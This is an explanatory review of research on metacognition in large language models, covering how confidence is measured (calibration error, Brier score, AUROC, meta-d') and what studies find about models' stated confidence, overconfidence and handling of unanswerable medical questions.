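# Metacognitive monitoring and control in large language models: what the evidence shows

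## What is metacognition, and how could a language model have it?

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. For example, a student monitors her learning when she notices that she hasn't understood a chapter, and controls it when she decides to reread the chapter. Psychologists have studied this ability in people experimentally since at least the 1960s. Since about 2022, researchers have run similar tests on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The ability matters in practice because a model that answers 80% of questions correctly is more useful if it can also tell which of its answers are wrong.

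Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested 20 models on 524 items. In one item, the model reads the claim that the speed of light is approximately 3 × 10⁸ metres per second, answers true or false, and rates its confidence from 1 to 5. It then chooses whether to keep or withdraw the answer, and whether to bet on being right. Cacioli took the keep-or-withdraw choice from a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith, in which people answered questions and then decided which answers to hand in.

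We can learn very little from a single item of this kind, because a model that answers "true" with confidence 5 might give a 5 to everything. We need many items to see whether the model withdraws its wrong answers more often than its right ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap between the two withdrawal rates averaged 39 percentage points across five tasks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was about zero, because the model kept nearly every answer, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although all its answers on four of the five tasks were correct.

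### The object level and the meta level

Most of the vocabulary for describing such results comes from research on human memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided cognition into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which holds a model of the object level. The meta level monitors the object level by receiving information from it, and controls it by sending back information that starts, continues, stops or changes what it is doing. The object level has no model of the meta level.

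Monitoring and control can each exist without the other. Control alone brings back no information, so a system can follow a fixed policy, such as "withdraw everything", without any information about which answers are wrong. A system can also have that information but be unable to use it. Cacioli describes the Gemini pattern as consistent with this second condition, monitoring without control, but the pattern is just as consistent with no monitoring at all. If a model keeps every answer, its choices cannot show whether it monitored their accuracy, so a separate measure of monitoring on the same items is needed.

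Nelson and Narens also sorted the judgements that people make about their own memory:

- An ease-of-learning judgement comes before study and predicts how hard an item will be to learn.
- A judgement of learning comes during or after study and predicts whether an item that one can recall now will still be there at the test.
- A feeling of knowing concerns an item that one cannot recall at the moment, such as a name that one expects to recognise in a list.
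- Confidence looks back at an answer already given.

People who fail to recall an answer can still predict, better than chance, whether they will recognise it, and a rough feeling of knowing comes faster than the answer. But people also make large errors. When Nelson and a colleague told students to study each item until they were certain they would recall it, the students later recalled only 49% of the items. The different predictive judgements also do not correlate highly with one another, so metacognition may not be a single ability that a person or a model has more or less of.

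In Nelson and Narens's account of recall, a person who thinks of a possible answer gives it only if their confidence in it exceeds a threshold. This threshold can change while memory stays the same. In a study on Mount Everest, climbers at high altitude were less likely to give wrong answers but recalled the right answer just as often. Similarly, how many answers a model withdraws depends partly on its confidence threshold, which is separate from how accurately it identifies wrong answers.

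Papers on language models use these terms loosely. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) ask a model for a "feeling of knowing" before it starts a problem and a "judgment of learning" after it has answered. Nelson and Narens would have called the second score confidence, because it rates an answer already given rather than predicting performance on a future test.

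In their 1990 chapter, Nelson and Narens treated a person's report about her own mind as data to explain, without assuming it was accurate. They compared this to studying a telescope to learn both what it shows correctly and what it distorts. We should treat a model's report that it is "90% sure" the same way.

### What happens inside a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks a token, often by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less random.

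A stack of layers computes the probabilities from the input. Each layer takes in a long list of numbers for each token and outputs a new list. These numbers are the model's activations. The computation for a new token can also use what the layers computed for earlier tokens. This matters for metacognition because a model that has just answered a question and is then asked "How sure are you?" has access to results of the processing that produced the answer, as well as the words of the answer. Experiments can test whether it uses those results.

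Nelson and Narens's framework also suggests how a language model could have metacognition, even though ordinary language models have no separate meta level built in. The framework defines its levels by the direction in which information flows, and a later layer or a later stretch of text could in principle carry information about earlier processing and change what comes next.

To find out what the activations contain, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from them. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports probe accuracy layer by layer for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In the smallest, with 28 layers, accuracy ranged from 45% to 71%, where guessing would give 50%. In a much larger model with 48 layers, a probe for what the paper calls computational effort scored 100% from the first layer. After one layer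 the model has done almost none of its processing, so the probe may well be picking up something in the wording of the prompt. A probe also shows only that information is present, and the model may never use it. To test whether it does, researchers use steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

A model can learn a new task in several ways. It can pick up the pattern from examples in its prompt, which leaves its weights (the numbers that training sets) unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on examples of the desired output, and reinforcement learning changes them by rewarding outputs that score well. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which bases the rewards on human preferences, to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

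### Five places to look for self-assessment

The simplest approach is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer arithmetic problems such as 952 − 55 and then state its confidence, such as "61%". To their knowledge, it was the first model to express calibrated confidence in its own answers in ordinary language. Confidence is calibrated if answers given with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time. They fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on different ones, such as naming any prime below 208. Its stated confidence stayed moderately calibrated on the new problems. It was clearly better than giving the same confidence every time, except on multiplication and division, where it was no better. Putting fifty examples in the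 prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning.

Lin and colleagues labelled each training problem with GPT-3's average success rate on problems of that type. A model could therefore do fairly well by identifying the type and giving its usual error rate on that type, without using any information about its work on the particular sum. They did rule out some similar shortcuts, such as relying on the size of the numbers.

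Researchers can also measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities, which requires no statement from the model about itself. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, the other paper that opened the subject, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and recorded the probability of each letter. In the largest models, these probabilities closely matched how often the answers were correct. Models trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated by comparison, although a single temperature adjustment largely corrected this.

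Confidence is harder to measure in free-form answers, because "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" make the same claim and divide the probability between them. The probability of one wording can therefore be low even when the probability of the claim is high. To avoid this problem, Kadavath and colleagues showed the model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability of "true". Answers for which this probability was above one half were right much more often than the model's answers in general.

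Researchers can measure output consistency without access to the model's probabilities. They ask the model the same question many times, with random sampling, and count how often the answers agree. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, point to a similar theory of human confidence, in which people feel more certain the more the candidate answers that come to mind agree with one another. With a language model, however, the researcher does the counting. Consistency measures how uncertain the model's output is, and a model could be highly inconsistent without any internal judgement that it is uncertain. Similarly, a researcher can read the probability of an answer token whether or not anything in the model responds to it.

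A model's choices are a fourth source, and the closest to research on animals, which cannot state how confident they are. Steyvers and Peters note that rats wait longer for a food reward when they are more likely to have chosen correctly. Cacioli's battery includes a task in which the model can answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Without the hint option, a model trying to maximise its score should decline only if its chance of being right is below 25%.

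A model may decline to answer for reasons unrelated to confidence, so a good experiment measures confidence separately. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) does this in the first of its four phases, in which the model answers multiple-choice questions without the option to decline. That option therefore cannot have influenced the token probabilities and stated confidence recorded in this phase. In the second phase, the model gets the same questions with the option added. In the third, the researchers steer the model's activations to see whether this changes how often it declines. In the fourth, they tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a given threshold.

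Researchers can also look for metacognition in a model's activations. Besides probes and steering, they use neurofeedback, a technique from neuroscience in which people see a live score computed from their own brain activity and try to change it. For language models, the prompt contains examples labelled with a score computed from the model's activations, and the model has to report the score for new text or shift it.

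Steyvers and Peters report that a model's token probabilities generally separate right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence does. This suggests that a model can have usable information about its own errors and still fail to put it into words.

### Privileged access and second-order processing

Finding a good confidence signal in any of these places does not show where the signal comes from. A model has privileged access if it can use information about its own internal state that an outside observer could not recover from its inputs and outputs. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer, but noted that such a model might be learning how hard questions are in general, which anyone could learn from the questions.

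Another distinction is between first-order processing, which does the task, and second-order processing, which represents something about the first-order processing, such as that it has probably gone wrong. Confidence could come directly from producing the answer, without any second-order processing, a possibility that *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* leaves open.

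### No agreed definition

Researchers do not agree on what "metacognition" means for a language model. In their July 2026 survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues conclude that the term has no clear definition and list uses that have little in common. Some researchers use it to mean a model's ability to judge its own competence from its internal representations. Others mean the model's belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true, and one asks for evidence that a model changes strategy when a task's constraints change. Many papers use the term for any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its answer, though Liu and colleagues note that this fits only loosely with its meaning in psychology.

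It is also unclear whether the word should apply to the model or to a larger system around it. Cao and colleagues collect a model's confidence scores and pass them to a separate classifier, which decides whether the model should try the problem again. The combined system monitors and controls in Nelson and Narens's sense, but the control comes from a program that the researchers added. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) likewise turns the psychological theory into a design for reasoning systems, with a monitoring step before the model starts to generate. It is a proposal without experiments, and is more about what could be built than about what present models do.

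A loose definition can also make progress look greater than it is. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) objects to treating a drop in hallucinations (confident false statements) as a gain in metacognition. A model that has learned more facts will make fewer false statements even if it is no better at telling which of its answers are wrong. The paper points instead to the working definition in psychology, a statistical match between how well someone performs and how well they report having performed. Whether this match is enough for genuine metacognition is disputed, but researchers can measure it.

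## How do researchers score a model's judgement of itself?

To score a model's confidence, researchers need a list of questions, the model's confidence in each answer, and a record of whether each answer was right. They can then measure calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the success rate, and discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the extreme example of someone who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. Her discrimination is perfect, but her calibration is terrible because all the answers she was 99% confident in were wrong.

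### Calibration and discrimination

The usual score for calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of right answers in the bin, and conf(b) is the average confidence in the bin. An ECE of 0 means that acc(b) and conf(b) are equal in every bin that contains answers. An ECE of 0.17 means that they differ by 17 percentage points on average, with each bin weighted by its number of answers.

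The Brier score does without bins. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, takes the difference between this outcome and the confidence, squares it, and averages over all the answers:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better.

Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold moves from high to low. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Steyvers and Peters use this interpretation. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the confidence values matters, so a model that subtracted 20 points from every rating would keep the same AUROC.

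These scores can disagree. For example, imaginary models A and B each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A's stated confidence is 70% on every question. Model B's is 95% on 60 questions, where it gets 57 right, and 75% on the other 40, where it gets 13 right.

| | ECE (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
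| Model B | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.86 |

Model A's ECE is 0 because its confidence equals its success rate. Model B is correct on 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence, but on only 32.5% of those it gives with 75% confidence. This gap of 42.5 points affects 40% of the questions, so Model B's ECE is 0.4 × 0.425 = 0.17. For the AUROC, there are 70 × 30 = 2,100 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. Model B gives the right answer higher confidence in 57 × 27 = 1,539 pairs and equal confidence in another 522. Counting each tie as half gives 1,800 out of 2,100, or an AUROC of about 0.86. For Model A, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

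Now suppose we can check only 40 answers by hand and must trust the other 60. Model A's confidence doesn't help us choose which to check, so we would trust about 18 wrong answers. With Model B, we would trust the 95% answers, and only 3 of them are wrong. We can also easily correct Model B's miscalibration. If we learn from some questions with known answers that its 75% answers are right only about 33% of the time, we can relabel them as 33%. Relabelling can't help with Model A, because it gives every answer the same confidence.

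Model B correctly gets the better Brier score here, but the score doesn't measure self-judgement alone. It adds a penalty for miscalibration to a term that depends only on accuracy, then subtracts a term that rewards separating right answers from wrong ones. For Model B, that is 0.07 + 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.19. The accuracy term can easily outweigh the other two. A third model that got 90% of its answers right and gave 90% confidence every time would have a Brier score of 0.09, much better than Model B's, even though its confidence gave no indication of which answers were wrong.

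### Allowing for skill at the task

AUROC is better for this purpose, but it also depends on how good the model is at the task. Signal detection theory explains why. Psychologists developed it for experiments on perception, such as deciding whether a faint tone was present. For a task with two possible answers, S1 and S2, the theory assumes that each question produces internal evidence that can be written as a single number. This number varies between questions, following one bell curve when S1 is correct and another, further to the right, when S2 is correct. The model answers S2 whenever the number exceeds a cut-off.

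Skill at the task is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. This distance is called d' ("d prime"):

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model answers S2 when S2 is correct, and the false-alarm rate is how often it answers S2 when S1 is correct. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A model with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16 has a d' of 2.0 and gets 84% of the questions right.

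The same evidence can also provide a measure of confidence. The answer is probably right if the evidence lies far from the cut-off and nearly a guess if it lies close, so the theory's ideal observer bases its confidence on this distance. But when the two curves overlap a lot, even an ideal observer often has strong evidence for the wrong answer. Although it makes perfect use of its evidence, an ideal observer with no bias towards either answer reaches an AUROC of only about 0.66 when d' is 1, and about 0.80 when d' is 2.

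Meta-d', which the psychologists Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced in 2012, puts confidence on the same scale as d'. It is the d' that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the model actually gave. Researchers find it by adjusting meta-d' and a set of confidence cut-offs until the predicted pattern of ratings, for right and wrong answers separately, fits the data as well as possible. Dividing by the actual d' gives metacognitive efficiency, or the M-ratio:

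M-ratio = meta-d' / d'

Suppose a model has a d' of 2.0 and a meta-d' of 1.2, so its M-ratio is 0.6. It gets 84% of the questions right, but its confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal observer who gets 73% right. Its AUROC would be about 0.69 instead of the 0.80 that its skill allows. The AUROC alone wouldn't show whether this was a skilled model whose confidence reflects only some of its evidence or a weaker model whose confidence reflects all of it.

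An M-ratio of 1 means the model's confidence uses all the evidence behind its answers. The ratio can exceed 1 if the model gains further information between answering and rating its confidence. Neither result shows second-order processing, because the ideal observer needs none to take its confidence directly from the evidence it used to answer.

Signal detection theory also separates discrimination from a general tendency to give high or low ratings, at least in principle. Simple correlations between confidence and accuracy can change with that tendency, as Fleming and Lau (2014) note in *How to measure metacognition*. The correction for skill is imperfect. Rahnev (2025) compared 17 measures in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* and found that the traditional ones depend strongly on task performance, while the M-ratio depends on it only weakly. The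 M-ratio is also noisy in human studies, where Guggenmos (2021) found in *Measuring metacognitive performance* that its test-retest reliability is quite poor with the usual number of trials.

### Language models on two-choice tasks

Noise is less of a problem with language models, because they can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 between 10,000 and 20,000 sentences per task. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, or whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the confidence ratings carried a good deal of information but always less than the ideal observer's would. Six of the nine combinations of model and task show how the scores relate:

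| Model and task | d' | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5, speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5, missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek, positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Mistral, speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Mistral, missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

GPT-5 has a much higher AUROC on positive and negative sentences than on speech and writing. Its M-ratio is practically the same on both, so most of the difference in AUROC probably comes from the second task being harder rather than from worse self-judgement. In the fourth and fifth rows, DeepSeek has the higher AUROC but Mistral has the higher M-ratio. This comparison changes both the model and the task, and Servajean and Servajean chose it to illustrate the problem. When they compared the three models on the same task, the two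 scores mostly agreed.

The last row shows a problem with relying on the M-ratio alone. Mistral's ratings are barely better than chance at picking out its errors, with an AUROC of 0.55, even though its M-ratio of 0.69 looks respectable. The AUROC is therefore more useful for deciding which answers to trust, while the M-ratio is more useful for comparing how well models of different skill monitor themselves.

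An earlier attempt shows how much the result can depend on where the confidence comes from. In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned multiple-choice questions from eight datasets into two-choice questions by pairing the right option with each wrong one. They estimated the level of skill that would explain the model's results if its metacognition were optimal, then divided this by its actual skill to get a score closely analogous to the M-ratio. Averaged over three ways of obtaining confidence, GPT-4 scored 0.55, GPT-3.5 scored 0.48 and LLaMA2-70B scored 0.32.

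A single score for GPT-4's metacognitive ability means little without the method, because the three ways of measuring confidence gave very different results. GPT-4 scored 0.36 when Wang and colleagues asked for its confidence directly, 0.56 when they had it propose several candidate answers, and 0.72 when they sampled its answer repeatedly and measured the consistency. GPT-3.5 scored 0.60 with repeated sampling, well above GPT-4's score when asked directly.

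Wang and colleagues' main evidence that their score separates metacognition from skill is that it hardly changes between datasets. When they simply asked GPT-3.5 for its confidence, the score stayed between 0.319 and 0.328 on everything from mathematics to business ethics, whereas AUROC and ECE varied far more. We would expect low variation if the correction for skill worked and the model monitored itself equally well on every dataset. But this range is surprisingly narrow, given that Servajean and Servajean's M-ratios for GPT-5 had a margin of error of about 0.05 either way even with 10,000 sentences per task. The score could also be stable because it is insensitive to real differences, which the comparison between datasets can't rule out.

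### Open-ended questions

Most questions people ask chatbots don't have two fixed answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026), a separate study from the monitoring battery, tried to apply the M-ratio to open-ended factual questions. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each answered 8,000 questions at seven temperature settings, giving 224,000 answers in total. Confidence was the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer. The paper's first version reported that AUROC and the M-ratio ranked the models in opposite order. Mistral came first on AUROC (0.86) and last on the M-ratio (0.85), while Gemma 2 came last on AUROC (0.75) and tied for first on the M-ratio (1.05).

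In a revised version from July 2026, Cacioli dropped the M-ratio and with it this result. An open-ended question involves no choice between S1 and S2, so an ordinary d' can't be calculated. In the first version, Cacioli instead calculated d' from how well the token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d' measures the same thing, so the ratio divides a quantity by itself and should be near 1 however well the model monitors its answers. For three of the four models, it was between 0.98 and 1.05. The reversed ranking therefore isn't sound evidence about these models, though Servajean and Servajean's results show that the two scores can disagree where both are defined.

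Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure from information theory. It measures how much a model's confidence reduces our uncertainty about whether an answer is right, as a share of our initial uncertainty. It doesn't require d' or bell curves. However, it ranked the four models exactly as AUROC did on both sets of questions, so it added little to the comparison between models in this study. It did predict how much each model's accuracy improved when the less confident half of its answers was dropped. Accuracy rose from 48% to 74% for the base version of Llama 3 and from 63% to 80% for Gemma 2.

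The revision also exposed a problem with marking. A program or a person has to decide whether a free-form answer is right, and the original program had penalised the most long-winded model. As a result, more accurate models appeared to have less informative confidence, but this pattern largely disappeared once Cacioli corrected the marks. Even then, a check by hand found that 18% of the answers still marked wrong were right, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4. When a marking program rejects a right answer that the model was sure of, the model looks overconfident and every score in this section gets worse.

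Some assumptions from research on perception also fit language models poorly. The standard method assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli measured the widths for token-probability confidence in right and wrong answers and found that their ratio ranged from 0.78 to 1.18 across models. Some versions of the theory allow unequal widths. The assumption that the evidence is a single number is harder to justify when a model is choosing among thousands of possible answers to a history question.

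### The confidence scale

Researchers who ask a model for its confidence usually offer a scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested whether the choice of scale matters, using questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each of their six main models relied on three values for 78% to 92% of its ratings, and none used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.

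This clustering makes the ECE unstable, because shifting a bin boundary can move a whole cluster into another bin. On one set of questions, the same answers and confidence ratings from GPT-5.2 gave an ECE of 0.082 with bins of equal width and 0.051 with bins holding equal numbers of answers. On a confidence scale from 0 to 20, the two methods gave 0.054 and 0.048.

The 0–20 scale also gave better confidence ratings. The M-ratio rose for all six models and for a seventh that Dai and Wang added as a check, for example from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. A scale from 0 to 5 was worse than either. Cacioli's objection probably applies to these M-ratios, because Dai and Wang also calculated d' from the confidence ratings. But meta-d' also rose for every model while accuracy stayed about the same, so the improvement doesn't depend on dividing by d'.

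The ratings probably cluster because the models tend to write round numbers. LLaMA-4-Maverick put 92% of its probability for the confidence rating on multiples of five on the 0–100 scale, but 67% on the 0–20 scale, although multiples of five make up a similar share of both scales. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 3 to 38, most ratings were still multiples of five, and Qwen3-30B went clearly outside the range on 21% of questions. When they raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models still gave ratings near the top, and GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell to 0.69.

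Researchers with access to token probabilities can avoid the clustering in another way. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, weighted the possible digits of the stated rating by the probability the model gave to each, instead of taking only the digits it wrote. If the model splits its probability between 80 and 90, the resulting value falls in between. This improved by 2.3 points their measure of how accuracy rises as the least confident answers are dropped, and it required no extra computation.

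Researchers who use token probabilities must also make choices, such as which piece of text to score. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Asking Is Not Enough*, varied such choices while keeping the request for stated confidence fixed. They found that the choices affect how stated confidence compares with token probability, and that researchers rarely specify them.

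## How accurate is the confidence that models put into words?

Most users can only learn how confident a chatbot is from what it writes, because they see neither its token probabilities nor the answers it would give on other tries. Early studies disagreed about how accurate this stated confidence is. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained with RLHF could state well-calibrated confidence on short factual questions. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that models were usually overconfident, especially on tasks that need expertise. Newer studies also mostly find overconfidence, but the amount depends heavily on how hard the questions are.

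### Overconfidence and difficulty

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. Nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

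Michael and colleagues wrote a question set called LifeEval to vary the difficulty without changing the type of question. The model reads a person's sex and current age and guesses their age at death. It then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the true probability for each guess. With a margin of 1 year, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence averaged 80.5%, but the true probability was 92.0%.

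The models' confidence falls as questions get harder, but much less than their accuracy does. This makes a model overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have known about in people since the 1970s and call the "hard-easy effect". We therefore can't assume that a model's measured overconfidence on one benchmark will apply to another, because the measurement partly reflects how hard the questions were.

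I would be cautious about treating LifeEval as a test of metacognition, however.

The uncertainty is about a stranger's death, so a model could calculate the right probability from life tables without monitoring its own thinking.

Other comparisons found differences between models' confidence and people's. Xu, Wen and colleagues, in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that the confidence of Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o responded less to difficulty than people's does. It also shifted in stereotyped ways when the prompt told the model to answer as an expert or a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age. The stated confidence therefore seems to depend partly on how sure such a speaker would sound. People tend to become more confident in their right answers and less confident in their wrong ones as questions get easier. *Metacognition of ChatGPT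 in confidence judgements* reports this pattern for people answering trivia questions, but not for GPT-4.

### People and chatbots on the same tasks

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave the same tasks to chatbots and nearly 1,000 people in five studies. In the first two, which involved predicting American football results and Oscar winners, neither people nor chatbots were consistently better at judging their own predictions. Gemini's average estimate of its Oscar score, 6.13 out of nine categories, matched its actual average. But its confidence in each prediction hardly separated right predictions from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.58, the same as people's. ChatGPT slightly overestimated its score but had an AUROC of 0.75.

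In the other three studies, participants estimated their total score twice. They did a few practice items with feedback, predicted their score for the main round, completed it without feedback, and then estimated how many items they had got right. These are the average scores for two of the studies, one on recognising rough sketches and one on trivia:

| Task | Participant | Number right | Predicted before | Estimated after |
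|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| 20 sketches | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| 20 sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| 22 trivia questions | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| 22 trivia questions | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| 22 trivia questions | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
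| 22 trivia questions | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

After the sketches, people's estimates moved closer to their true scores, while both chatbots' estimates moved further away. Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch on average but estimated afterwards that it had recognised 14. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the study, concluded more generally that only the people appeared able to adjust their expectations.

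The trivia results don't fit that conclusion. Both Claude models estimated their scores more accurately after the task than before it, whereas people predicted theirs well beforehand but were too pessimistic afterward. In the fifth study, on facts about an unnamed university that nobody could look up, Claude Haiku's estimates again improved slightly and the other three chatbots' got worse. Across the three studies, chatbots' estimates improved in three of ten comparisons and got worse in six. People's estimates clearly improved in only one of the three studies.

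Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from their experience of doing a task, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that chatbots have no such experience. This would not explain why the Claude models improved. ChatGPT's confidence in individual sketches also distinguished right guesses from wrong ones about as well as people's did (AUROC 0.76 against 0.79), but its estimate of its total score was still far too high.

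### Questions that have no answer

A model should be least confident when a question can't be answered. Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Lack Essential Metacognition for Reliable Medical Reasoning* with MetaMedQA, a benchmark of 1,373 multiple-choice questions, most of them in the style of the US medical licensing exam. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, each question offers four ordinary options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know / cannot answer". The last option is correct for 162 questions. Of these, 100 concern the Glianorex, an organ that doesn't exist, and some of the others refer to missing images.

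GPT-4o chose "I don't know" on only 3.7% of the 162 questions. When the prompt warned that some questions might be unanswerable, it chose that answer on 44% to 52% of the 162, depending on the warning's wording. It could apparently identify many unanswerable questions, but rarely did so without a warning.

Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, objects that a multiple-choice test relies on the model interpreting the question as its author did. Hills asked GPT-4o who is most at risk of "Glianorex Hyperactivity Disorder", and it picked one of the four ordinary options. When Hills then asked "Could you be wrong?", it replied that the disorder appeared to be hypothetical or fictional. Choosing the most plausible option is a sensible way to take an exam, so the first answer may not show that GPT-4o failed to notice anything odd. But the follow-up question encourages doubt, and a few examples aren't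 enough to estimate how often it would also make the model doubt its right answers.

The newest results show that the problem remains. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, ran MetaMedQA on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in September 2026 without any warning. It chose "I don't know" on 8.6% of the unanswerable questions. The older GPT-5.5 did so on 56.2% in *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), but that study also required the model to state whether it needed more information, which may have worked as a warning. Under the same conditions as GPT-5.5, the much weaker gpt-4.1-nano chose it on 25.9%, three times GPT-6 Sol's rate. What the model is asked to do therefore probably matters more here than its ability.

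Studies seem to disagree about whether models become less confident when information is removed from answerable questions. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that on 500 medical questions, models' confidence stayed largely the same as information was removed and accuracy fell. But in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Ahmad (2026) found that a medical model's confidence fell when information was missing from 45 invented cases. The model's confidence was also higher for right diagnoses than for wrong ones after Ahmad adjusted for the strength of the evidence, so it didn't just reflect how clear-cut each case was. Both results can be true if confidence falls a little while accuracy falls a lot, as in LifeEval. However, Ahmad's test was small and covered only one model.

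### Figures for recent models

Calibration has improved on ordinary exam questions. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, asked six models 2,000 medical questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The table compares four of these models with GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. It also gives GPT-6 Sol's results on the benchmarks PubMedQA, which asks for a conclusion from a research abstract, and DiagnosisArena, which uses difficult published cases.

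| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Medical exam | 85.7% | 0.127 | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 | Medical exam | 90.4% | 0.094 | not given |
| GPT-5 | Medical exam | 91.1% | 0.063 | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Medical exam | 88.6% | 0.060 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | MetaMedQA | 84.9% | 0.062 | 0.82 |
| GPT-6 Sol | MetaMedQA | 82.7% | 0.146 | 0.80 |
| GPT-6 Sol | PubMedQA | 78.2% | 0.141 | 0.73 |
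| GPT-6 Sol | DiagnosisArena | 82.4% | 0.084 | 0.77 |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about half the calibration error of GPT-4o. Accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration, since Gemini 2.5 was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but clearly more overconfident. Calibration also varied by topic. The expected calibration error, averaged over the six models, was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

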